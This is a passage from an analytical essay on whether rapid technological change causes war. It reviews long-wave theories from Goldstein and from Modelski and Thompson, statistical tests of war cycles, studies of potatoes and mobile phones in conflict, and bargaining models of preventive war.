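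$$\Pr(X \ge 9) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{8} \frac{e^{-3.98}\,3.98^k}{k!} \approx 0.02$$

A two-sided test, which allows for fast change making war either more or less likely, reserves 2.5 percent for each possibility. At the 5 percent level, it would reject "no effect" only if there were at least nine large wars in thirty years, or none. A one-sided test for an increase would require only eight, because the probability of eight or more if there were no effect is slightly below 5 percent.

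The next table shows how often such a test would detect a real increase.

| True rate of large wars, compared with normal | Expected in thirty years | Chance of at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.0 | 15% |
| 2 times | 8.0 | 40% |
| 2.5 times | 9.9 | 66% |
| 3 times | 11.9 | 84% |

The true rate of large wars would have to be almost 2.9 times normal for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, the usual target when researchers plan a study. If fast change raised the rate by half, it would cause two additional large wars every thirty years on average, each with tens of thousands of deaths or more, but the test would miss the effect about 85 percent of the time. Finding no significant link would therefore be only weak evidence against a moderate effect.

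More years of fast technological change would make an increase in war easier to detect, but only slowly. The three waves of breakthrough patents cover 46 years up to 2003. Even with all three combined, the rate of war would have to be about 2.4 times normal for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a 50 percent increase with the same reliability would take nearly three centuries of fast change.

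These calculations are optimistic because they treat the normal rate of war as known. An estimate based on only 24 wars has a standard error of about a fifth of its value. The calculations also assume that the years of rapid technological change are agreed on, but different measures give different years. If researchers choose a period that includes some slow years, the additional wars will be harder to detect.

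For the years from 1914 to 1939, the 11 percent chance from Clauset's simulations is fairer than a figure that assumes the years were picked in advance, because people single them out for their wars. On that assumption, the period would pass the test easily. At the average rate, 26 years should have about 3.4 large wars, and the chance of ten or more is only 0.3 percent.

The frequency claim is easier to test because all 95 wars on the interstate list can be used. At the average rate, a thirty-year period should have about 16 wars, and a test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 85 percent increase. The extreme-war claim is much harder to test because Clauset's model implies a war as deadly as the Second World War only about once every 161 years. If fast change tripled that risk for thirty years, there would still be a 57 percent chance of no such war in that time.

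## Innovation waves and great power wars since 1495

A longer historical record includes more periods of fast change and more large wars. Several researchers who have studied one believe that the economy moves in long waves of about fifty years and that the deadliest wars follow the same cycle. The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff made the idea famous in the 1920s. In an upswing, growth is fast and prices rise, while in a downswing, growth is slow and prices stagnate or fall. Kondratieff thought major wars tended to come in upswings because growing economies compete harder for markets and raw materials.

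Economists disagree about what causes long waves. One theory, dating back to Joseph Schumpeter, is that innovations arrive in clusters, and each cluster sets off decades of growth. *Long-Wave Economic Cycles* lists this theory beside several rivals and notes that long waves are harder to verify than ordinary business cycles, partly because any record contains few of them. If clusters of innovation started the upswings, and upswings led to large wars, rapid technological change would predict war, but with a long delay.

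### How Goldstein matched wars to waves

Goldstein's *Long Cycles* (1988) contains the most detailed study of the link between these waves and war. Goldstein took most of his dates for the waves from four other scholars, as he explains in *The Long Wave Debate 3*. Fernand Braudel's dates for Europe cover 1495 to 1650, Andre Gunder Frank's for Britain run to 1790, Kondratieff's run to 1917, and Ernest Mandel's cover the rest. The resulting phases last between 10 and 39 years. In *Defining Long Cycles*, Goldstein defends the uneven lengths by arguing that a social cycle is a repeating sequence of events, which need not take the same time on each repetition.

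He took the wars and the counts of great power deaths from Levy's list. He assigned a war to a phase if at least 60 percent of its years fell in that phase and no more than three fell in another. Six of the 64 wars between great powers fitted no phase, so he left them out. The table gives average annual battle deaths in each downswing and in the upswing that followed.

| Downswing | Deaths per year | Next upswing | Deaths per year | Deadliest war in the upswing |
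|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1508 | 1,900 | 1509–1528 | 8,000 | Ottoman War of 1521 |
| 1529–1538 | 6,000 | 1539–1558 | 13,800 | Ottoman War of 1537 |
| 1559–1574 | 3,800 | 1575–1594 | 2,300 | Austro-Turkish War |
| 1595–1620 | 4,300 | 1621–1649 | 60,900 | Thirty Years' War |
| 1650–1688 | 17,100 | 1689–1719 | 63,100 | War of the Spanish Succession |
| 1720–1746 | 17,100 | 1747–1761 | 66,100 | Seven Years' War |
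| 1762–1789 | 1,200 | 1790–1813 | 105,500 | Napoleonic Wars |
| 1814–1847 | 0 | 1848–1871 | 18,800 | Crimean War |
| 1872–1892 | 0 | 1893–1916 | 322,200 | First World War |
| 1917–1939 | 900 | 1940–1967 | 496,500 | Second World War |

Wars were about equally frequent in upswings (31) and downswings (27). But up to 1892, about six times as many soldiers died per year in upswings as in downswings. With the twentieth century included, the ratio is 21 to 1. Very severe wars, which killed more than 500 soldiers a year per million Europeans, were under way in 40 percent of upswing years and 6 percent of downswing years. Goldstein concludes that wars are much bigger in upswings but hardly more frequent. This is evidence for the severity claim and against the frequency claim.

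The pattern looks too regular to be chance. Nine of the ten upswings were deadlier than the downswing before them, and a fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses only about 1 percent of the time. However, most of the deaths come from a few wars, as one would expect from a fat-tailed distribution. Up to 1892, about 88 percent of the deaths in upswings came from five conflicts: the Thirty Years' War, the War of the League of Augsburg, the War of the Spanish Succession, the Seven Years' War, and the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, counted as one.

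### Dates that already contain the wars

The coin calculation assumes that the phase dates are independent of the wars. But Goldstein's dates up to the 1920s come mainly from prices, and wars push up prices by increasing demand and disrupting supply. If a great war causes inflation and the upswing ends when prices peak, the war will fall in the upswing whatever the economy was doing beforehand. The price peaks of 1650, 1762, 1814, 1872 and 1917 all came within two years of the end of a major war.

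Goldstein tested the direction of influence using Granger causality, which checks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another. Since 1790, past wars have helped predict prices, but past prices have not helped predict wars. The effect of wars on prices was weaker between 1618 and 1815, and he found no significant effect before 1648, so reverse causation is most serious for the later waves. The sixfold difference is therefore good evidence that large wars and inflation coincide, but much weaker evidence that economic growth leads to large wars.

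The ratio of 21 to 1 is especially fragile because it assigns every death in the First World War to the upswing that ended in 1916, although the war lasted until 1918. When Goldstein spread each war's deaths over its years and split them at the turning points, the ratio fell to a little over 4 to 1.

The Second World War is an even bigger problem. The earlier great wars came near the end of an upswing, but this one came at the beginning. Mandel dated the start of the upswing to 1940 for the United States and 1948 for Europe, and Goldstein chose the American date because the United States was the leading economy. With the European date, the war would fall in the downswing, and the ratio would drop from 21 to about 1.3.

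Goldstein calls the Second World War an anomaly. He suggests that it came early because the First World War had not settled which power would lead, and because industrial growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan gave the world the resources for another great war sooner. He admits that this explanation is ad hoc, that five centuries contain at best ten long waves, and that an exception in the latest one could mark the start of a new pattern.

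### Full treasuries and the place of innovation

Goldstein explains the link in *Toward a Theory of Long Waves*, a later chapter of the same book. He mainly argues that big wars are expensive, so governments can fight them only after a long period of growth has filled their treasuries. He adds that when several powers grow at once, they compete for the same resources and markets. War then uses up money and destroys factories and farms, so growth slows, governments can no longer afford large wars, and the economy recovers. This cycle takes about fifty years.

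Some historical evidence supports each half of this cycle. Spain's bankruptcy in 1596 halted its war against France. Wheeler studied 44 national cases since 1815 and found that wars other than the Second World War had overwhelmingly negative effects on industrial growth. But Goldstein says the argument about cost applies best to the first few centuries after 1500, when rulers hired mercenaries who stopped fighting if they weren't paid. His own figures show the weakest link between upswings and severe wars from 1495 to 1620, when the cost argument implies it should have been among the strongest.

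In Goldstein's sequence, innovation grows fastest when production, prices and war are all low, because slow growth pushes firms to try something new. These innovations help start the next period of growth. As production picks up, firms have less reason to experiment, so innovation slows at about the time wars start to become more severe, and stagnates as their severity increases. In *The Predictive Power of Long Wave Theory, 1989-2004*, Goldstein applied the sequence to recent decades and dated the end of innovation's growth to about 1999, the low point of war to about 2001 and the next peak of war to the late 2020s.

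If he is right, rapid innovation is a sign of peace in the near term and of larger wars about a generation later. Innovation raises the risk of larger wars only indirectly, by making countries richer. The argument concerns innovation in the whole economy and does not require new weapons.

Goldstein calls the evidence on innovation weak. Of the 55 economic series he collected, 28 record prices and only nine record innovation or invention. Long-wave researchers compiled much of the innovation data themselves, so their theories may have influenced what they counted.

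Later patent evidence fits his sequence fairly well. Kelly and colleagues found three waves of breakthrough patents. The first two, from 1870 to 1880 and from 1920 to 1935, fall almost entirely in his downswings, and the third began in 1985, five years after the price peak he dates to 1980. This is useful support because they did not use prices or wars to find the waves. But three waves are very few, and the third continued well past 1999.

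### New industries before global wars

The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson give technology a more direct role. In their theory, growth comes from radical innovations that create new industries or trade routes, called leading sectors, which appear first in one country. That country earns large profits while it has little competition and uses them to build a powerful navy. As other countries catch up, a global war eventually decides who will lead next. The winner then has a second burst of growth.

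In *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, Rasler and Thompson list five global wars since 1494. The dates of the growth periods below come from *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena*, which traces the waves back to tenth-century China.

| Leading economy | First burst of growth | Global war | Second burst of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | African gold, 1460–1494 | 1494–1516 | Indian pepper, 1516–1540 |
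| Netherlands | Baltic and Atlantic trade, 1560–1580 | 1580–1608 | Asian trade, 1609–1640 |
| Britain | Trade with America and Asia, 1660–1688 | 1688–1713 | The same trade, 1713–1740 |
| Britain again | Cotton and iron, 1763–1792 | 1792–1815 | Railways and steam, 1815–1850 |
| United States | Steel, chemicals and electricity, 1873–1914 | 1914–1945 | Cars, aircraft and electronics, 1945–1973 |

Rasler and Thompson argue that the danger of global war is greatest when the leading sea power is declining while a strong land power, such as Napoleonic France or imperial Germany, is trying to dominate Europe. In their theory, a burst of innovation and new industries could pass without a global war if there were no such challenger. Unlike Goldstein, they treat the two world wars as a single struggle, so the Second World War is not an exception.

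The match between growth and war in the table is less impressive than it looks. Every first burst ends in the exact year a global war begins, which suggests that the wars helped determine how the bursts were dated. Rasler and Thompson also reserve the term "global war" for conflicts that produced a new leader, so it is true by definition that global wars decide who leads. This definition excludes the Thirty Years' War, which killed about two million great power soldiers by Levy's count, more than the Napoleonic Wars, but includes the Dutch and English struggle against Spain, although the closest entry on Levy's list, the War of the Armada, has only 48,000 deaths.

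In 1994, Rasler and Thompson also tested parts of the theory with data from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, comparing two series at a time. They found that rapid growth in leading sectors comes before economic leadership, which comes before naval leadership. They also found that innovation and leadership help to predict warfare, and that war affects later innovation. In 1997, Thompson and the political scientist Rafael Reuveny largely confirmed these results with a model that included several series at once.

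But as Rasler and Thompson acknowledge, both sets of tests measured British and American warfare and preparations for war, not global wars. The tests therefore show that innovation in the leading country is connected with that country's own military activity. They can't establish that new industries cause global wars, because the data cover at most two of the five global wars.

### Leadership in new industries or broad use of technology

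In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise depends most on how widely it uses general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, rather than on dominating new industries. General-purpose technologies improve work across the whole economy, but their spread takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

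Ding compares the two theories across three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most celebrated new industries, but the United States became the strongest economy because its factories used machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry. Many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did, which Ding attributes to computing spreading faster through the American economy.

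These cases show which countries become richer and more productive, not when they go to war. They still affect the argument about war, since many theories hold that states fight when the balance of power between them is changing. If Ding is right, a breakthrough in a new industry is a poor guide to which country will gain power, and the gain will come later and more gradually than Modelski and Thompson suppose. Governments may nevertheless react to the breakthrough itself, because they can see who leads in a new industry long before they know who will make the best use of it.

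### Whether there is a cycle at all

Levy found "no hints of any cyclical pattern" in the list of wars. Goldstein replied that Levy had only inspected the data by eye, without running a statistical test for cycles. Goldstein measured how closely the severity of war in each year matched its severity a given number of years earlier. He found no fifty-year cycle for the years since 1815. For the whole period since 1495, the match was closest at a gap of fifty to sixty years, but it was only borderline statistically significant.

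In *When is a Wave a Wave* (2005), the economist Silverberg tested the same war data with spectral analysis, which measures the strength of regular cycles of different lengths in a series. Silverberg found no distinct fifty-year cycle after accounting for the clustering of war deaths and their long-run trend. The political scientist Nathaniel Beck had reached a similar result in 1991.

Silverberg also tested Modelski and Thompson's claim that naval leadership follows a cycle of about 110 years. Their index first identifies a leading power for each period between global wars and then measures its share of the world's sea power, even in years when another country had a larger fleet. This builds their dates into the index. Silverberg replaced it with a standard measure of concentration,

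$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is country $i$'s share of sea power. If one country owned every warship, $H$ would be 1, and if four countries had equal fleets, it would be 0.25. This measure showed no distinct 110-year cycle.

In both series, slow fluctuations were generally larger than fast ones, but no single length stood out. In such a series, the strongest apparent cycle always lasts about half as long as the record. Silverberg thinks this explains why economists with 100 to 150 years of data kept finding cycles of fifty or sixty years, while political scientists with 500 years of data found longer ones.

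Goldstein, Rasler and Thompson consider these tests irrelevant because none of the three claims that the waves have a fixed length. Silverberg answers that almost any random series of ups and downs would count as a cycle if its length could vary freely. This is a serious objection, since a theory of war is of little use if the only way to tell when the next upswing will end is to wait for the war. The tests don't rule out a looser link. Beck rejected long waves in both wars and inflation but still found a connection between the two.

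The evidence for long waves in output is weaker than the evidence for waves in prices. Goldstein (1987), in *Long Waves in War, Production, Prices, and Wages*, reports only "weaker" waves in world production since 1750, which run about a decade ahead of the waves in war. Reliable figures for production start around 1790, so researchers can test this part of the theory on only about four waves. They might also see waves that aren't there. In a computer model by Silverberg and a colleague, innovations arrived without long waves, but the economy responded slowly to them, and its output rose and fell in what looked like long waves linked to innovation.

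### Forecasts and recent restatements

Goldstein's theory has had some success as a forecast. In the late 1980s, when Cold War military spending was high, he predicted a decade of peace and prosperity, and the 1990s brought both. When he checked this in 2005, he used only three US data series and measured war by military spending instead of battle deaths. He found that US growth had become steadier but not clearly faster. He then projected strong growth and rising inflation until about 2015, but the 2008 financial crisis caused a deep recession, and US inflation mostly stayed low until 2021.

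Other forecasts from long wave researchers did worse. *War Cycles* (Tausch 2007) quotes one prediction of a global war between 2010 and 2020 and another that gave even odds of one by about 2020, with either Japan or a Europe led by Germany as America's most likely opponent. Neither war happened. Tausch concedes that "waves" is a better word than "cycles" but argues that the pattern continued after the Cold War. His evidence is a set of flexible curves, one for each of three periods between 1495 and 1945. These curves can bend up to five times, so they can fit many irregular series and are weak evidence of a repeating pattern.

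Recent work has mostly restated Modelski's theory rather than tested it. Mandle (2025), in *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*, uses the cycle to compare the United States and China with Britain and Germany before 1914. China is gaining power faster than Germany did, but the United States has kept a wider lead over its rival than Britain had. *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena* suggests that the waves might fade if several countries shared the lead in new technology, because those countries' bursts of growth would no longer coincide.

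The remaining forecasts will be hard to prove wrong. Goldstein expects the greatest danger between 2015 and 2030, while Rasler and Thompson put the next possible global war between 2030 and 2050. A great power war at almost any time in those 35 years would seem to confirm one theory or the other, even if its timing were random.

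## Whether technology causes war or war causes technology

Even if large wars clearly coincided with periods of rapid invention, this wouldn't show that invention caused the wars. War can speed up invention, and in Goldstein's theory each affects the other. Rivalry between states might also cause both, as might economic growth, by paying for more laboratories and larger armies.

Knowing whether a technology or a war came first doesn't settle which caused the other, because governments that expect a war prepare for it. The United States set up a committee for weapons research in June 1940, eighteen months before the attack on Pearl Harbor brought it into the Second World War, but the committee's research was a response to the war already under way in Europe. Large wars are also frequent enough that inventions made after one war usually precede the next.

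### How war speeds up invention

In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied the work of the National Defense Research Committee and its successor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. From 1940 to 1945, the two agencies signed more than 2,200 research contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. Before the war, the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture. At the height of the war, it funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the prewar share and almost twice the peak share during the Cold War.

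The war also changed what people invented. Radar made up 6.6 percent of the patents from the office's research, compared with 0.2 percent of all US patents from 1933 to 1940.

To measure the lasting effect, Gross and Sampat sorted patents into clusters by county and field of technology. They calculated what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 came from the office's research. Before 1940, clusters with large and small shares had grown at similar rates. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no such funding. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the main radar laboratory in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. Communications patents there rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1965 were more than ten times the prewar number.

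Most of the later patents came from firms that had not worked for the office and did not cite its inventions. Clusters that received little government money after the war grew about as much as those that received a lot. Gross and Sampat conclude that wartime research had brought together enough skilled people and firms to attract others.

The office did not choose fields and places at random, so some of them might have flourished anyway, though their similar growth before 1940 makes this less likely. The effect came entirely from the 5 percent of counties that were already the most inventive. Patenting declined in the least funded clusters, so some research may simply have moved. The 40 to 50 percent is therefore a gap between places, and the country gained less overall. Gross and Sampat also compared the US with Britain and France, and found that US patents in the most heavily funded fields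 grew over 50 percent more after the war. These findings are good evidence that the war redirected American invention, but weaker evidence that it increased the total.

The war in Ukraine is a more recent example. In the Economics Observatory's *Can researchers predict conflicts and their consequences?*, the economist Ron Smith writes that drone warfare advanced faster in two years of that war than in 20 years of research backed by the US government. He explains that armies in wartime shorten safety and reliability tests and set aside ethical objections to get weapons sooner. He does not say how he measures progress, so the comparison is an expert's judgment. Hariri and Wingender date the armed drone to 1995, so a list of when technologies first appeared would miss how quickly armies improved drones during the war.

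Smith adds that the same money and scientists might have produced more inventions in civilian research, where there is less secrecy. In 1973, Clifford Cocks discovered an important method of encryption at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, which kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT rediscovered it in 1977.

### Rulers who learned by fighting

The economic historian Philip Hoffman applies a similar idea to early modern Europe. Gunpowder weapons originated in China, and armies across Eurasia used them expertly, but by the 1700s Europeans were far ahead. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), Hoffman models rulers as competing in a kind of tournament while their armies learn by doing, so that weapons improve with use. He argues that competition between rulers, which historians often cite to explain Europe's lead, can't alone explain why Europeans improved the weapons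 more than anyone else.

A simple tournament shows how this could work. Two rulers fight over a prize worth $P$, such as territory or glory. Ruler 1 uses an amount $z_1$ of military resources, at a cost of $c_1$ per unit, and the chance of winning equals that ruler's share of all the resources used. Ruler 1's expected gain is

$$P\,\frac{z_1}{z_1+z_2} - c_1 z_1$$

and ruler 2's is similar. If each makes the best choice given what the other does, together they use

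$$z_1+z_2 = \frac{P}{c_1+c_2}$$

When the prize is larger or resources are cheaper, rulers fight more, so their armies get more practice and their weapons improve faster. Evenly matched rulers each expect to gain a quarter of the prize after paying for their forces. A ruler whose resources cost nine times as much as the rival's expects to gain only 1 percent, so even a small fixed cost of going to war would prevent a war between them.

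In Hoffman's account, the value of the prize and the balance between rulers determine both whether they fight and how quickly their weapons improve. Wars and inventions would therefore rise and fall together even if no invention caused a war. Hoffman argues that differences in political incentives and military conditions explain why the rest of Eurasia fell behind. But there are only a few regions to compare, and we know which one pulled ahead, so other theories could fit the same history.

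Hoffman counts colonialism among the consequences of Europe's lead. If he is right, war led to better weapons within Europe, and those weapons then made wars of conquest possible elsewhere. The standard list of interstate wars leaves out most of those conquests, so it would miss much of the second effect.

### Military technology over 10,000 years

Over a much longer period, the character of individual states seems to matter less. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) tracks the main military technologies of preindustrial societies around the world over almost 10,000 years, using the Seshat historical database. It finds that advances were strongly related to world population, connections between regions, and earlier breakthroughs such as ironworking and horse riding. A state's own population, territory and sophistication of government played no major role.

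A larger population has more potential inventors, and connected regions can copy one another. These results don't rule out an effect of war, because none of these factors measures how often a society fought, and invaders could have travelled the same routes as ideas. But the results weaken theories that attribute military progress to large or well-governed states.

Hoffman's emphasis on political incentives need not conflict with this, because he is explaining a lead of a few centuries in one family of weapons, which could easily disappear in an average over ten millennia. Military technology and the number of wars could also both rise over thousands of years without either causing the other, because a larger world population can mean both more inventors and more armies.

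### Potatoes and battles

Researchers can partly avoid these problems by studying a technology that arrived for reasons unrelated to local wars. Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues (2019) did this with the potato in *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900*. They treat 1700 as the date when this South American crop became a staple in Europe. Potatoes produce far more calories per acre than grain, but only where the soil and climate suit them.

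In theory, a better crop could either prevent or encourage fighting. If the same land feeds more people, they have less reason to fight over it, and higher wages make soldiering less attractive. But cheap food also makes armies cheaper to maintain. A war fought in 1778 and 1779 became known as the Potato War because foraging soldiers relied so heavily on potatoes.

Iyigun and colleagues recorded where battles took place in Europe, North Africa and the Near East from 1401 to 1900. They divided the map into 274 squares, each 400 kilometers wide, and the five centuries into ten periods of fifty years. Their main equation is

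$$y_{it} = \beta\,(\text{Potato}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \text{controls} + \delta_i + \rho_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of battles in square $i$ during period $t$ (a battle that continues into another calendar year counts again). $\text{Potato}_i$ is how well potatoes grow there, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after 1700 and 0 before. The term $\delta_i$ removes lasting differences between places, $\rho_t$ removes changes that affected every place equally, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random error. The controls include how well each square suits older crops. A negative $\beta$ means that battles fell more, or rose less, in places suited to potatoes.

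They estimate $\beta$ at −11.3. This means that a square one standard deviation more suitable than another had 1.7 fewer battles every fifty years, compared with an average of 1.8 per square. The effect is large but uncertain, with a 95 percent range from about 0.3 to 3.2 fewer battles. In a further test, they found that new outbreaks of fighting became less likely, with no clear change in how long fighting lasted. The 2017 version of the study attributes the result to fewer civil conflicts, so the result may reveal little about war between states.

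Iyigun and colleagues found no significant shift of fighting from potato-growing regions to their neighbors, and the result was similar when they left out wars between distant opponents. But they excluded 1,491 colonial and sea battles, about four-fifths of them from after 1700, so the study can't show whether better-fed European states fought more overseas.

The timing of the fall is a bigger problem. Iyigun and colleagues also estimated $\beta$ separately for each fifty-year period, relative to 1401–1450. With that first period counted as zero, the estimates average 6.4 up to 1700 and −4.9 afterward, which accounts for the total fall of 11.3. More than half of the fall therefore comes from extra fighting before 1700 in regions suited to potatoes, particularly in the late sixteenth century. Fighting there might have returned to normal even without potatoes. None of the four estimates after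 1700 is statistically significant, and the one for 1851–1900 is close to zero, so they only weakly support the claim that the reduction was permanent.

### Mobile phones in Africa and Iraq

Mobile phones appear to have made violent conflict more likely in Africa. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, expected phones to help rebels organize because leaders could use them to coordinate distant groups and check whether members were doing their share of the fighting, especially in rural areas that never had landlines.

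They divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometers wide and compared network coverage in 2007 with deadly political violence in 2008. Coverage reached 37 percent of the squares, and 3.3 percent had at least one deadly event. After adjusting for population, income, terrain, past conflict and distance from the capital, they estimated that an average square without coverage had about a 1 percent chance of violence. Coverage raised this chance by half a percentage point in the simpler models, and by one to three points in models that accounted for differences between countries.

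This is a relative increase of between 50 and almost 300 percent, but phones may not explain all of it. Violence spreads between neighboring areas, and when Pierskalla and Hollenbach controlled for nearby violence in the previous year, the effect was no longer statistically significant in the simpler models, though it remained clear in some of the others. Phones may also make violence more likely to appear in the news reports used for the data. The researchers reply that the effect was weaker far from capitals, where phones should have improved reporting the most.

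Fighting can also destroy phone towers, which would hide some of the effect. To deal with this, Pierskalla and Hollenbach used the quality of each country's business regulation to predict its coverage, assuming that regulation affects violence only through phones. The estimated effect then jumped to 29 percentage points, or 18 after allowing for violence nearby. These figures are hard to believe when only 3.3 percent of squares had any violence, so regulation is probably related to violence in other ways. Pierskalla and Hollenbach also followed the same squares over three years and again found more violence with coverage. But coverage grew only from 37 to 38 percent between 2007 and 2008, which left few squares where the effect of gaining a network could be measured.

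In a 2012 working paper, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann compared changes in insurgent attacks between Iraqi districts as the mobile phone network expanded, and found that successful attacks fell where coverage improved. They suggest that phones helped American and Iraqi forces more than the insurgents, because the forces could monitor calls and residents could report insurgents at less risk. But the insurgents used phones too, and usually spared phone towers while attacking other infrastructure.

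The contrast may reflect how well each government could use the network. Pierskalla and Hollenbach doubt that African states could easily copy the surveillance and tip lines used in Iraq. The contrast could also come partly from what each study measured. Shapiro and Weidmann counted successful insurgent attacks, while Pierskalla and Hollenbach looked for any deadly political violence, including fighting between groups outside the government.

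### Why the overall pace may be the wrong variable

Other research on communications has found similar contrasts. Pierskalla and Hollenbach cite one study that found hate radio increased killings during the Rwandan genocide, and another that found rebels were less likely to challenge governments where radio and television were widespread. The same technology can therefore have opposite effects, depending on who controls it and how they use it.

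This makes the speed of invention a poor predictor of war. Suppose that $n$ new technologies arrive in a decade and that technology $k$ changes the expected number of wars by $b_k$. The total change is

$$\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{n} b_k$$

If the effects of individual technologies on the number of wars are independent and average zero, the expected total is zero, however many technologies there are. Doubling the number of technologies increases the typical size of the total change, up or down, by about 41 percent (a factor of $\sqrt{2}$). Faster invention would then make the number of wars less predictable but not higher on average. If the average effect were positive, faster invention would increase the expected number of wars, but a few studies of potatoes, phones and broadcasting can't establish that average. These studies also mostly concern violence within countries, which may respond to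 technology differently from war between states.

Researchers could better test the link between technology and war by grouping technologies by what they change than by counting patents or new weapons. Technologies can change, for example, the value of land, the cost of feeding an army, or the ability of rebels to organize and of governments to find them.

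## New weapons, shifting power and preventive war

A new technology can change which of two states would win a war. Many theorists think the danger is greatest before the change is complete, while the declining state can still win. That state may start a preventive war to stop its rival from becoming stronger later. Levy describes the logic in *Preventive War* as "better now than later", and the particular dispute matters less than the balance of power. The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way. That is one historian's judgment, and governments that attack first usually have reasons to present the war as a precaution.

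### Why states fight when a deal would be better

Two states that expect the same result from a war could both gain by agreeing to something similar without the losses of fighting, so it is puzzling that they sometimes fight. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 10 in the fighting whoever wins. War is then worth 40 to each side, and both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

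One explanation for war is that states misjudge their chances of victory. Another, which the political scientist James Fearon developed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), applies even when they agree on those chances. A state that is about to become stronger can promise to keep today's terms, but no court or police force will hold it to the promise. Its rival knows it will demand more once it is stronger, and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

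In this account, the declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear an attack. Fearon's example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of so much oil would have given it great bargaining power over Washington.

### How large a shift leads to war

A simple model shows how large the shift has to be. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as the yearly income from a disputed province. The winner of a war takes all the prizes from then on. The declining state would win with probability $p$ now and $p-D$ from the next period onward. Each state values next period's prize at $d$ times this period's, where $d$ is less than 1, so the whole stream of prizes is worth $1/(1-d)$. War costs the declining state $c$, measured in prizes. Attacking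 now is worth

$$\frac{p}{1-d} - c$$

After the shift, the rising state only needs to offer terms as good as a later war. Before it, the most the rising state can concede is the whole prize for one period. The best peace available is therefore worth

$$1 + d\left[\frac{p-D}{1-d} - c\right]$$

The declining state prefers war when the first amount exceeds the second, which simplifies to

$$\frac{dD}{1-d} > (1-p) + (1-d)c$$

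The left side is the loss the shift will cause. On the right, $1-p$ is the most the rising state can add to the declining state's expected share this period, and $(1-d)c$ is the saving from putting off the cost of war. This is Fearon's condition in different symbols. It applies as long as fighting after the shift would still be worth something.

If $p = 0.6$ and $d = 0.9$, all the prizes together are worth 10. If war costs 1, attacking now is worth 5 to the declining state. When its chance of winning is about to fall by 10 points, peace is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$, so it attacks. When the fall is only 5 points, peace is worth 5.05, so it accepts peace. It attacks if the fall is larger than about 6 points. If war costs 4, this threshold rises to about 9 points. If war costs 5 or more, attacking is worth no more than the single prize that the rising state can concede today, so no shift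 leads to war.

The shift also has to last. If the 10-point fall reversed after one period, the declining state could expect better terms, and peace would again be worth 5.05. Speed matters because it limits how much the rising state can concede in time. If the declining state lost the same 10 points in two steps of 5, the rising state would have two periods to make concessions, and neither step would lead to war.

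The 6-point line is so low because the rising state makes all the offers and keeps everything that the two sides save by not fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition that does not depend on who makes the offers:

$$d\,M_{t+1} - M_t > B - (M_t + N_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is what the rising state could secure by fighting in period $t$, $N_t$ is what the declining state could secure, and $B$ is the value of all the prizes. War follows if the rising state's prospects improve in one period by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. In the example, if each side would lose 1 by fighting, peace would save them 2 in total, and the fall has to reach about 26 points. For falls between 6 and 26 points, the outcome depends on which state can dictate terms. Historians can rarely estimate a state's chance of victory that precisely, so the model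 is hard to test on any single war.

### Slow shifts and rising states that attack

A slow shift can also cause war if it lasts long enough. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls by 11 points in each of five periods, from 60 percent to 5 percent. Each drop is well below 26 points. But by the fifth period the rising state could secure 8.5 by fighting, which is worth about 5.02 today, while the declining state can secure 5 by attacking now. Together they would need more than the 10 available, so no peaceful arrangement can satisfy both states throughout. Decades of faster industrial growth could therefore be as dangerous as a sudden invention.

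However, growth does not always make a state stronger in war. Japan attacked the Western powers in 1941 even though it was catching up with them. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, explain this with a model in which a growing industrial country needs more and more imported raw materials, while the leading power can blockade it. The country's chances in a war get worse even as its economy catches up, so it has a reason to attack early. They say that wars for leadership are too rare to test this statistically, so they rely on historical accounts of Japan and of Germany before both world wars. They don't claim that imports alone explain any of these conflicts.

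New weapons can also lead to war after they arrive, if the terms of peace don't adjust to the change in power. In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020) compare a state's chance of winning a war with the share of resources that existing institutions give it. Their simplest version assumes that the cost of war is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of the whole prize. The chance of war then equals the gap between the state's chance of winning and its share, so a state with a 70 percent chance of winning but only a 40 percent share would have a 30 percent chance of attacking. They report correlations in data on interstate wars that fit the theory. Fearon's model leaves out this danger because it assumes that the terms adjust immediately.

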